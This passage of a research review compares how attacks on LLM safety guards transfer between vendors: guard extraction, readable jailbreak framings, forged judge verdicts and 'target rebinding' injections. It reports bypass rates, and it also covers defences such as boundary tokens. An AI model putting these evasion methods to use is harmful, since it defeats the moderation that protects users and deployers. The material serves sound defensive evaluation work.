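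Microsoft says it regularly adds new defences to Prompt Shields, so the service may have changed since the test. The company's documentation, *Prompt Shields*, lists attacks that use encodings and character transformations among those the service recognises, but it doesn't mention normalising the text. It also advises customers to add further layers of validation because the service may miss attacks. When Mindgard updated its summary in December 2025, it said it had notified all the affected parties but did not report any fixes.

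In 2025, Microsoft also announced Spotlighting, which marks documents so that the chat model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's message. According to Microsoft, it is off by default. It could limit the damage from an injection that Prompt Shields misses, but it doesn't change how the detector classifies an edited text.

### Training a copy of a hosted guard

An attacker who finds no suitable open guard can try guard extraction, which means building a stand-in by imitating the hosted guard. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (November 2025) imitated the guards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using an open Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters as the stand-in.

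In each round, the stand-in answers a batch of prompts and the hosted system scores the answers. Training then adjusts the stand-in so that its answers score higher. To make the next batch, the procedure combines and varies the prompts on which the two systems differ most, which concentrates the queries where the stand-in most needs training. Copying a system cost less than $85 in fees.

The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 between the stand-in and the original guard, measured with a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. This doesn't show that the two block the same prompts, because two systems can give matching answers on values and still differ in what they block.

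Yao and colleagues also tested whether the stand-ins could distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was between 84% and 90%, and the stand-ins detected 74% to 85% of the malicious prompts. These figures appear to measure agreement with the test sets' labels, not with the hosted systems' decisions, so a classifier could score well without resembling ChatGPT.

Comparing the answers directly shows a larger gap. On the jailbreak prompts, with GPT-4o as the grader, ChatGPT's answers had an average toxicity score of 0.170 and its stand-in's had 0.375. With Llama Guard as the grader, the scores were 0.025 and 0.201. On the injection prompts, the scores were much closer, and GPT-4o scored the stand-in slightly lower than ChatGPT. But even identical averages wouldn't show that the two systems fail on the same prompts.

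It is also unclear whether the stand-ins copied a separate guard, the chat model's own trained refusals, or both, because Yao and colleagues sent their queries to complete chat systems. An attacker who wants to get past only the guard would need to distinguish the two sources of refusals.

In their section on transferability, Yao and colleagues trained a stand-in model on jailbreak prompts and tested it on injections, and also did the reverse, with accuracies of 80% to 87%. This measures how well the stand-in handles a different kind of prompt. They did not prepare attacks on a stand-in and try them on the original model.

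Even if a stand-in model agrees with the original on ordinary prompts, attacks built on it may not transfer. An attacker searches for unusual texts that the stand-in misclassifies, and the original may classify those same texts correctly. In an extreme case, Nakkiran made images to avoid weaknesses that classifiers share, and they almost never fooled even a newly trained copy of the classifier they targeted.

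*MIRAGE* (2026) sent attacks from a stand-in to commercial systems, but it used images and aimed to cause false alarms. The method alters a photograph so that image-editing services refuse to edit it, which protects the person shown. *MIRAGE* tried OpenAI's public moderation service as a stand-in for the hidden moderation inside such products. Images optimised against the public service didn't reliably trigger the hidden moderation, which, according to the paper, differs from the public service even in OpenAI's own image product.

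Yao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three defences against extraction: looking for suspicious patterns of queries, withholding or blurring the responses to them, and changing the guard's policy over time. Microsoft limits how fast customers can query Prompt Shields, which slows both extraction and trial-and-error attacks. But computing a ranking on an open guard requires no queries to the hosted service, and an attacker can spread a few thousand queries over several days or accounts.

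Regular updates have a similar effect to the third suggestion, because a stand-in trained on one version may match the next less well. Google Cloud introduced a new injection filter in May 2026 and another version of its filters in September. Customers can choose the latest version, a stable one or a fixed version number, so two customers may be running different filters. An attack tuned on one customer's filter may therefore need to transfer to the other's, even though both filters are Google's.

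## Readable jailbreak templates sent to several guards

Without searching for a new attack or having access to the guard, an attacker can copy a readable template that has worked elsewhere, such as a role-play or a claim to be doing research. This approach depends on exact-text transfer, which researchers can test by sending the same prompts to many guards.

### Why a framing might carry over

Vendors train guards to consider context, since a guard that blocked every mention of poison would be useless to a pharmacist. A template that gives a false but plausible purpose exploits that training, and it may work on several guards because vendors train them similarly. An optimised string often depends on how one model responds to unusual tokens. Hu and colleagues' results on decision models fit this explanation, since adding a flawed argument changed far more decisions than altering the spelling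 or wording did.

Popular jailbreak templates circulate publicly, so vendors can collect them and train guards to recognise them. A familiar role-play may then make a guard flag a request it would otherwise have passed.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found that readable attacks don't always transfer even between chat models from one vendor. An automated search combined strategies such as role-play and false authority with encodings such as Base64, and kept the prompts that worked best on one generation of Google's Gemma models. These prompts drew harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time from the model they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% from other generations. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the transferred prompts did worse than plain requests, which succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4.

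However, a guard's verdict is closer to a chat model's decision to refuse, and transfer was much higher when measured by refusals. Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 refused only about half of the prompts made for other generations, although most of their answers were harmless. Low transfer of harmful answers between chat models therefore doesn't rule out higher transfer between guards.

### Ten guards on the same 1,445 prompts

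In a comparison published in November 2025, Young sent 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts to ten open guards. The prompts are divided into 12 attack categories in the paper's figures, but 21 in its text. The table covers nine of the guards. "Public" prompts come from published datasets, and Young wrote the "new" ones for the study.

| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
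|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
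| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The tenth guard, a community version of the first Llama Guard, caught 4.5% of the harmful prompts but had an overall accuracy of 38.0%. A guard that passed everything would score 35%, the share of harmless prompts. Similarly, ShieldGemma 9B had an overall accuracy of 54.7% even though it missed two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

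Young reports results by category only for all the guards combined. They were wrong on 8.9% to 27.8% of the plainly worded requests from JailbreakBench, depending on the type of harm. On jailbreak prompts from two public collections, the error rates were 54.8% and 56.9%. The error rate was 76.6% on new prompts with a research pretext and 96.8% on new prompts with a business pretext, such as a security test.

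The higher rates suggest that framings work on guards from many vendors, but they aren't bypass rates, because Young didn't send the same requests with and without a framing. Some jailbreak prompts also contain no harmful request. One tells the model that it no longer has any restrictions, and a guard that checks only for harmful content may be right to pass it.

Some guards sometimes failed to give a verdict because they answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Given one role-play prompt, the Nemotron guard adopted the persona and wrote that it would ignore the rules. If an application lets a request through whenever it can't read the verdict, these replies have the same effect as "safe".

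The guards' scores also depend on the prompt format used to query them. Young tested five guards with seven formats. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by about one percentage point. A gap between two vendors' guards can therefore partly reflect the choice of format.

### Prompts unlikely to be in the training data

Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. Young suggests the guards may have fitted public benchmarks too closely, perhaps because those prompts were in their training data, but acknowledges the results can't prove this.

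The public set also contains far more harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets most prompts through scores better on it. Rough estimates from the totals, counting only harmful prompts, show the largest drops in the guards that did best on known jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, and WildGuard fell from about 84% to between 37% and 44%. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its apparent drop of 26 points disappears.

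Many of the new prompts are not clearly harmful. One asks what processes a company has for detecting gradual wear in machinery. Another asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and a third asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a deployer might well want a guard to allow all three. The results on these prompts are therefore good evidence that guards from different vendors respond similarly to polite, professional wording, but weaker evidence that the guards let harmful requests through.

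### Guards that judge the answer

A template aimed at a chat model may have less effect on an output guard, because a harmful answer can be recognisable whatever the pretext. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested output guards on chat models' answers to eight attacks. Most of the answers came from Llama 2 7B, and three people labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the guards' accuracy on six of the attacks.

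| Attack on the chat model | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 27B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 86% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 57% |
| TAP | 88% | 81% | 51% | 47% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 82% | 84% | 76% | 67% | 44% |
| Puzzler | 82% | 82% | 37% | 27% | 26% |
| GCG | 89% | 76% | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| Adaptive attack | 98% | 50% | 94% | 68% | 0% |

PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request until the chat model complies. DrAttack splits the request into parts, Puzzler replaces the request with clues, and the adaptive attack uses the chat model's output probabilities. The remaining attacks, DAN and AutoDAN, have identical figures for every guard, which is probably an error in the paper.

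ShieldGemma 9B scored 57% on PAIR and ShieldGemma 27B scored 42%, but the 9B version scored mainly by passing harmless answers and caught almost none of the harmful ones. Across all the attacks, it caught 3.5% of harmful answers, compared with 41.7% for the 27B version and 94.2% for WildGuard. On a mix of eight benchmarks, ShieldGemma 9B caught 10.5% and WildGuard 88.2%, so the gap between them seems to reflect their general performance more than these attacks.

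Guards from the same vendor can differ as much as guards from different vendors. All 50 answers to the adaptive attack were harmful, so a guard's accuracy on them is the share it caught. Llama Guard 3 missed three and Llama Guard 4 missed 25, so Llama Guard 4 missed at least 22 answers that Llama Guard 3 caught. But Llama Guard 4 did much better than Llama Guard 3 on Puzzler.

### Hosted services on the same jailbreaks

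Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared hosted services on five sets of attacks. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own product was in the comparison. Their measure was a weighted F1 score:

| Service | Harmful questions (SAGE) | WildJailbreak | Long jailbreaks | Advanced jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
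| Azure Content Safety | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.077 | 0.816 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.994 | 0.854 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.941 |

The advanced jailbreaks are readable prompts that had already worked on chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Bedrock caught about 99% of them, OpenAI's endpoint 55% and Azure's service 4%. These rates are calculated from each service's F1 score, F, as F/(2 − F), which assumes that every prompt in the set is harmful.

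Bedrock scored high on the jailbreaks but only 0.112 on a public collection of harmless prompts, most of which ask the model to play a role. By the same formula, it passed about 6% of these prompts. OpenAI's and Azure's services both scored above 0.99 on the same collection. Bedrock may have caught the jailbreaks partly by flagging role-play itself.

These figures include no baseline for the same requests without a jailbreak, so they don't show how much the framings helped. Azure's service scored close to zero even on direct harmful questions, which had little framing. It is also unclear what the services received, because Kumar and colleagues describe guards as filters on a model's answers but test some judges with instructions about user queries.

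### One sentence tested on six judges

Li and colleagues (October 2026) come closer to isolating the effect of a framing. They sent identical attacks to eight systems: Jev, two GPT judges, three GLM judges, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. They used 50 attack variants from 13 families, usually with 100 cases per condition. The success rates they report are bypass rates.

When unaltered inputs were repeated to measure random variation, Jev changed its action 1.0% of the time on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and the five general-purpose judges changed theirs 4.8% to 8.6% of the time. Claiming to be a security researcher got 6% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, which changed its action on 7.5% of repeated requests even without the claim. Telling the judge to ignore its question worked on none of the six systems.

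One added sentence had a much larger effect. It asked only for a general explanation of why someone might do what the request described, and said this was for a training slide about warning signs. GPT-6 Astra and Jev had each flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests. With the added sentence, 56% of GPT-6 Astra's flagged requests passed, but only 9% of Jev's. The rate was 54% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% to 28% on the GLM judges. The difference between Jev and the GPT judges is much larger than chance would explain, but Jev's 9% isn't clearly different from GLM-5.1's 15%.

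Li and colleagues then separated the innocent motive from the request for an explanation:

| Judge | Teaching purpose only | Request for an explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 57% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 15% |

On the five general-purpose judges, the request for an explanation made the attack work, and adding the teaching purpose weakened it on all three GLM judges. Li and colleagues suggest that calling something safety training may signal that the subject is harmful. However, the purpose-only version also asked the model not to leave out any detail, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stated purpose.

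The explanation request is the clearest evidence here that a readable framing carries over between vendors. The same words, not tuned to a particular judge, got roughly a third to over half of flagged requests past judges from two vendors. They didn't carry over to Jev, which has a different design.

Jev resisted by a narrow margin. For one of its questions, Jev rates how much harm would follow if the assistant complied. This severity score runs from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 turns a review into a block. The explanation request lowered Jev's average score from 2.53 to 2.23, so a slightly stronger sentence might have pushed many requests below 2. Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the other judges. But all seven harmful requests that passed Jev had low-confidence severity scores, so sending uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught them.

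### When a pass is the right answer

A judge may be right to pass the reframed request, because the message now asks why someone might commit a harmful act, and answering that may do little harm. Li and colleagues interpret the general-purpose judges as rating the answer the message asks for, and Jev as rating the harmful request inside it. If so, the judges are assessing different things, and the 56% figure may overstate GPT-6 Astra's weakness.

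The guard was right to pass a message if the chat model's answer explains only the motives, but if the answer also gives the method, the framing has worked as an attack. Li and colleagues didn't collect the chat model's answers, so their results don't show which passes were errors.

Added text can change the correct verdict as well as the guard's, as Liu and colleagues objected about one suffix used on Jev. This problem affects every transfer rate for readable framings, because two vendors' guards may pass the same text because both have judged it correctly. A deployer who still wants such messages blocked needs a policy that covers harmful requests inside harmless ones, since a second guard with the same policy may reach the same verdict.

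### The same text on a different task

Li and colleagues also tested phishing emails, which require a judge to weigh the sender, links and tone together. Without an attack, Jev caught 62 of 100 phishing emails, the GPT judges 61 and 64, the GLM judges 77 to 81, and Llama Guard 3 52. The training-example sentence got 62% of the emails Llama Guard 3 had flagged, about 32, past that judge. It got none past Jev and 0% to 28% past the five general-purpose judges.

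The same sentence raised Prompt Guard 2's detection of prompt injections from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on injections treats a sentence about the input as a sign of attack. However, they had lowered the detector's threshold considerably, because at 0.5 it would have flagged none of the injections. Without results for harmless text containing the same sentence, we can't tell whether the detector got better at recognising the attacks or would flag any text with that sentence in it.

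Transfer can also depend on the task, so a deployer can't assume that a guard that resisted an attack on one task will resist it on another. Li and colleagues added forged fields to indicate that an earlier check had found the content safe. None of these forgeries got ordinary harmful requests past Jev. On phishing emails, a combined forgery got 29% of flagged items past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra, 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% to 11% past the GLM judges.

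### Which prompts both guards miss

Separate accuracies don't reveal how often two guards miss the same prompt, because the formula for joint failure also needs the correlation between their misses. They do set limits. If the guards miss shares p1 and p2 of the same harmful prompts, then

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p1, p2)

The limits on how often two guards miss the same prompt are narrow when one guard is very strong or both are weak. On the advanced jailbreaks, OpenAI's endpoint missed about 45% and Azure's service 96%, so between 41% and 45% got past both, and adding Azure's service would have helped little. Adding Bedrock would have cut the misses to about 1% at most. For guards in the middle, the limits are too wide to be much use. ShieldGemma 2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard each failed on about 55% of Young's harmful prompts, so anywhere from 10% to 55% could have got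 past both.

Young reports that 291 prompts each defeated at least seven of the ten guards. Most were role-play jailbreaks or requests with a research pretext. If the guards' errors were independent, their individual error rates on harmful prompts would predict only about 140 such prompts. The ten guards include three versions of Llama Guard and two each of ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, so any prompt that defeated seven guards must have defeated guards from at least three families. Some of the excess probably comes from prompts with debatable labels or from jailbreaks that some guards aren't designed to detect.

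The guards' misses overlapped almost completely on the 28 prompts with a business pretext. The best guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, caught seven. The pooled error rate of 96.8% implies that all the other guards together caught only one or two, so almost any pair without Llama Guard 3 1B would have missed nearly all 28. Llama Guard 3 1B also gave wrong or unusable answers on 36% of harmless prompts, so its seven catches may not mean that it recognised anything harmful.

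Researchers who run comparisons like these already have the data to measure overlap directly. Young compared pairs of guards with McNemar's test, which uses the number of prompts that only the first guard got right and the number that only the second got right. With those two counts for harmful prompts and each guard's accuracy on them, readers could calculate exactly how many both guards missed. Young reports the significance of the differences but not the counts. Li and colleagues sent the same cases to all their systems, so they could also measure overlap from the individual verdicts.

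## Injected text that takes over a guard's own task

A guard built on a language model receives its instructions in the same prompt as the text it judges. An attacker who controls that text can add instructions, a verdict or a second task, and the guard may not recognize which parts came from the developer. Vendors lay out their prompts differently, so injected text that imitates one guard's prompt may have no effect on another guard. But an attacker can read the second guard's template and write a new imitation, so prompt injection is a good test of whether a method can transfer when the exact text doesn't.

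### One stream of text

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a single prompt that contains the list of violations, an instruction to judge either the user's or the AI's messages, the conversation, and the answer format. Only ordinary words and labels separate the policy from the untrusted conversation. The paper warns that the guard "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks". *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) repeats the warning for a compressed version of a later guard.

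Shieldstral's prompt has three labelled fields: an instruction about how strict to be, a yes/no question, and the document to judge. According to *Shieldstral*, the developers trained the model on many paraphrases of the instructions and questions so that it would work with whatever wording a customer chose. A guard this flexible may also accept a question an attacker wrote.

Chat models separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results with role markers, which are usually special tokens that ordinary text can't produce. A vendor could mark the guard's policy in the same way, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give reasons to doubt that this is enough in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different role markers so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.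 In a test conversation, the probes gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% average probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85% when Ye and colleagues marked the entire conversation as the user's text, so the writing style outweighed the marker.

The same confusion helped predict which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, success rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most. Ye and colleagues also attacked chat models by adding fake reasoning in the target model's style. The success rate of this attack fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the same argument in a different style. None of these experiments used a guard, but the conversation test was on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make the smaller of the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

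OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to obey the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the user tries to make the model say that access is granted, against the system message. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.512, where higher is better, while the original gpt-oss-20b scored 0.639. OpenAI ran this test with the guard acting as a chatbot, a use it advises against, so the score doesn't measure how often injected text changes a classification.

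### Persuasion and forged verdicts

The simplest injection is a command, such as an instruction to ignore the harmful part of the text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested injections on GPT-4o mini as a classifier of security log entries. Telling the model to disregard its instructions never made it call a malicious entry benign. Notes that claimed to come from the security team succeeded 68% of the time with a simple prompt and 15% with a more structured one. The paper suggests that safety training has taught models to resist the familiar command, while a forged authority changes how the model weighs the evidence.

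Attackers can also forge the guard's verdict by adding text that looks like the result of a completed check. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) did this to Guardrails, a framework OpenAI released in October 2025. Its jailbreak detector is a general-purpose model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, prompted to act as a judge. The framework blocks a prompt when the judge's stated confidence reaches the recommended threshold of 0.7.

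McCauley and Schulz sent a known jailbreak, which the judge rated as an attack with 95% confidence. They then added fake judge output with a lower confidence figure and a false threshold. The judge reported the fake figure, the framework let the prompt through, and the chat model answered the harmful request. When they lowered the real threshold to 0.6, the framework blocked the prompt again, so the judge had apparently copied the attacker's number rather than classifying the prompt as harmless. A similar forgery on a web page got past the framework's detector for injections in tool results.

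McCauley and Schulz of HiddenLayer conclude that if a chat model is open to prompt injection, a judge of the same type will be too. That is plausible, but their examples don't show that sharing a model caused the failure. The attacking prompt had one part written for the chat model and another for the judge. They gave no success rates and didn't try a judge from a different vendor, which might also have copied the fake figure. Sharing a model would still save an attacker work, since anything they learn about how the chat model responds to injected text probably applies to the judge.

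Forged verdicts have had mixed success elsewhere. Li and colleagues tried them on Jev, where they worked on some phishing emails but not on ordinary harmful requests. Kanwat tried four versions on Shieldstral, including a fake moderation record and a note of approval from a safety team, and they cleared 6% to 19% of 200 flagged items.

### Grading the wrong text

In target rebinding, the attacker leaves the harmful request in place and adds a complete imitation of the guard's task, including a harmless decoy text for the guard to grade. The added text doesn't tell the guard what to answer or supply an answer. If the attack works, the guard returns a correct verdict on the decoy instead of judging the harmful request. Telling the guard to ignore instructions in the content doesn't help, because the added text need not contain any.

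Kanwat hypothesizes that a guard grades the last complete task in its prompt. For Shieldstral, a complete task is a question and a document. If so, a forged question or a forged document alone should have little effect, and the verdict should depend on how harmful the decoy is. A guard that was following the attacker's orders would respond to instructions instead.

Kanwat wrote down most of the predictions and the test procedure before running the main experiment. The experiment used 75 requests from AdvBench, a public set of short harmful requests. Shieldstral had scored all 75 above 0.9 without an attack.

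| Text added after the harmful request | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard the section above | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| Forged instruction field | 0% |
| Forged instruction and question | 0% |
| Forged document | 9% |
| Forged question and document | 100% |
| Forged instruction, question and document | 92% |

The forged question and document lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. Even at a threshold of 0.1, 84% of the requests got through. Persuasion does not easily explain the last row, where the forged instruction field slightly weakened the attack. That field contained the order to disregard the section above, so it should have strengthened the attack if the guard were obeying orders.

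A follow-up test on 39 requests kept the forgery the same and changed only the decoy. A harmless decoy cleared all 39 requests, a borderline decoy that scored only 0.03 alone cleared 33%, and a decoy that Shieldstral flagged when shown alone cleared none.

The borderline result shows that the original request still affected the guard's verdict. If the guard had graded only the decoy, every score would have been near 0.03, but the median was 0.71. A larger test with 150 requests and 40 decoys gave similar results. Decoys that scored below 0.1 got 98% of requests past the guard and those above 0.9 got none past it, but the bypass rate didn't fall steadily between those extremes.

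Kanwat also checked some simpler explanations. Giving more weight to whatever comes last does not fully explain Shieldstral's errors. The forgery worked much better after the request than before it (100% against 15%), but harmless filler at the end got no harmful requests through. Changing the subject was not enough either. When the forged question was unrelated to safety and the forged document repeated the harmful request, at most 9% got through, so the attack needed to give the guard a harmless document to grade.

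The attacker didn't need to know much about the deployment. Seven styles of label got 83% to 100% of requests past Shieldstral, while the same words without labels got none through. A general question about safety worked on 89% of requests. Five guessed questions used together worked on all of them, though none matched the developer's question. Keeping that question secret therefore gave Shieldstral no protection.

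All this evidence comes from the guard's behaviour. Kanwat tried to find the mechanism inside the model by copying activations from one run into another, but the test was uninformative. Kanwat copied activations at the forged labels and question, which were the same in both runs, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict, but not at the request or the decoy, where the two runs differed.

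### The same method on five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark, GuardRebind, to test whether forgeries work on other vendors' guards. Its 52 attack families differ in features such as label style, language, and the number and position of forged tasks. Kanwat ran four guards locally and tested each on 600 harmful items from six public datasets. Kanwat accessed gpt-oss-safeguard through a paid service and tested it on 200 items.

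| Guard | Harmful items flagged without an attack | Best of 52 families | Forgery of the guard's own task | Instructions only | Forgery with a harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50% | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 62% | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 28% | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 89% | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
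| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 57% | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The last four columns give bypass rates. The rates for the best of the 52 families, 93.4% to 100%, overstate what an attacker would achieve at the first attempt, because Kanwat chose the best family for each guard after seeing the results. The columns for instructions and harmful decoys also give the rates for the strongest of several attacks. The column for the forgery of the guard's own task gives a fairer estimate, because Kanwat fixed that attack before the final tests. The forged text always came after the request, and its bypass rates were 71.7% to 100%.

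The difference between Shieldstral's 71.7% on the benchmark and its 100% in the earlier experiment may reflect how the two tests were set up. The earlier experiment used one fixed decoy and one fixed question on short requests from a single dataset. The benchmark drew decoys and questions from pools and used more varied items, some of which Shieldstral had flagged with less confidence.

### Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard

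The difference between exact-text and method transfer is clearest when the same kind of forgery goes to several guards. On Llama Guard 3, a single forged question and document with a harmless decoy cleared 84% to 100% of flagged items in every language and label style that Kanwat tried, including styles that didn't resemble Meta's. On Qwen3Guard, forgeries with generic labels cleared at most 18.3%, and on gpt-oss-safeguard, a forged pair in a generic style cleared 2% to 13%. Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 would therefore usually fail on the other two guards.

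Qwen3Guard stopped resisting once the forgery matched its format. In a trial on 40 flagged items, forging only a new conversation cleared five. Forging everything the guard normally receives (the end of the first task, a new policy and list of categories, and a new conversation) cleared all 40. Items stayed flagged when the same forgery contained a harmful decoy, with a median score of 0.997. In the main benchmark, forging the whole task cleared 81.7% of 536 flagged items.

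This forgery was about 1,350 characters long, compared with 110 to 210 for those written for the other guards. Its length alone does not explain its effect, because harmless filler of the same length cleared only 4.7%. Qwen3Guard flagged more harmful items than any other guard in the benchmark, but a forgery written for it cleared most of them, so being a stronger classifier did not make it resistant to injection.

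These results are the clearest evidence that an attack method can transfer between vendors' guards when a specific text doesn't. The attacker has to rewrite the forgery to match each guard's prompt format but doesn't need gradients, scores or a long search. Vendors of open guards publish these formats so that developers can use the guards. All the guards Kanwat tested have open weights. A hosted moderation service with a hidden template would be harder to imitate, but these experiments don't show how much harder.

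Part of the problem may be how the vendors define the task. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are supposed to assess only the last user message in a conversation, so a forged later message could count as the right text to grade. This can't fully explain the problem with Qwen3Guard, since a forged conversation alone rarely worked against it.

Llama Guard 3 is also vulnerable to harmless text placed after the request. With no forged task, this text cleared 41.2% of the guard's flagged items, compared with 4.3% on Shieldstral. A lone forged document cleared 53% to 69%. Rebinding still seems to matter, because the full forgery cleared up to 59 percentage points more than harmless text did.

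### ShieldGemma fails differently

ShieldGemma's results don't fit the hypothesis. A forged instruction, question and document cleared 83.3% of the items it had flagged when the decoy was harmless and 84.3% when it was harmful. If ShieldGemma had been grading the decoy, the harmful one should have kept the text flagged, as it usually did on the other four guards. Instructions alone also cleared 20.2%, contrary to Kanwat's prediction of at most 10% on every guard. The added text seems to weaken ShieldGemma's detection more generally, perhaps by making the whole input look less like the harmful prompts it learned to recognise.

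In Kanwat's headline comparison, the 100% success rate for the best attack family covers only the 168 of 600 harmful items (28%) that ShieldGemma flagged at the standard threshold. The comparison doesn't show how well the attack would work at a lower threshold.

### A role boundary isn't enough

gpt-oss-safeguard has the design that seems most likely to prevent injection, with the policy in the system message and the untrusted content in the user's. The strongest forgery still cleared all 113 flagged items. Because it included an instruction to disregard earlier text, that result could reflect persuasion. Kanwat's forgery of the guard's own format had no such instruction and cleared 71.7%. In an earlier test on 30 requests, forged structure with a harmless decoy and no command cleared 93%, while a harmful decoy cleared none. A command to return the "safe" label, with no forgery, cleared 20%.

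The attacker in these tests left the real system message unchanged and added text that imitated new messages from the developer and the user. The guard appears to have treated these messages as a new task. One would expect this from Ye and colleagues' results on chat models, although Kanwat didn't measure how gpt-oss-safeguard represented the forged text internally.

The way an application reads the guard's answer can make these attacks more likely to succeed. When a text contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned one verdict for each. Kanwat counted the item as flagged if any verdict was a violation. If an application acted only on the last verdict, the bypass rate for two attack families would rise from about 3% to between 87% and 91%. A developer can prevent this by treating multiple verdicts as an error or acting on the most severe one.

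Kanwat also tried a forgery on Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and is the largest guard in Meta's series to be tested this way. With the forged markers added, the guard passed all 29 requests it had flagged before, but it passed none when the text included only a plain statement that the content was safe. The forged markers may have broken the hosting company's chat template instead of making the guard grade a different text, so this result shows only that the guard can be bypassed.

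Apart from gpt-oss-safeguard, the guards in the main benchmark had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. Larger versions of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard might respond differently. Kanwat, an independent researcher, was the paper's only author. The tests used mostly short English texts and included no retrieved documents, tool results or long conversations, although those are common routes for prompt injection. Kanwat also did not test whether a chat model would answer the harmful request with the forged task still attached.

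### Marking and training against forged tasks

Adding a warning about injected instructions to Shieldstral's policy made no difference. Altering the labels' brackets, removing the labels or fencing off the document with a random marker still let 88% to 93% of requests through, although Kanwat had predicted that neutralising the labels would stop the attack.

Kanwat's own defence has two parts. The first uses boundary tokens, special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the untrusted document:

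1. The software prepares the guard's normal prompt with an empty space for the document.
2. It converts the document into tokens separately, with the recognition of special tokens switched off. Any imitation of a special token in the text therefore becomes ordinary tokens.
3. It places two reserved tokens around the document. No text the attacker writes can produce them.

This leaves the content intact, including any forged labels. The reserved tokens have to suit each guard's tokeniser. Even after step 2, ordinary text can still produce some of the added tokens in Qwen3Guard's and ShieldGemma's vocabularies, so those tokens wouldn't work as boundaries.

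The guard also has to learn what the boundary means. Without further training, the boundary tokens left the bypass rate almost unchanged, at 76.8% compared with 75.0%. The second part of the defence therefore trains the guard to score the whole document at least as high as its most harmful part. The original guard, frozen so that it can't change, supplies the target score:

target(c) = max( f(c), highest f(s) among the parts s )

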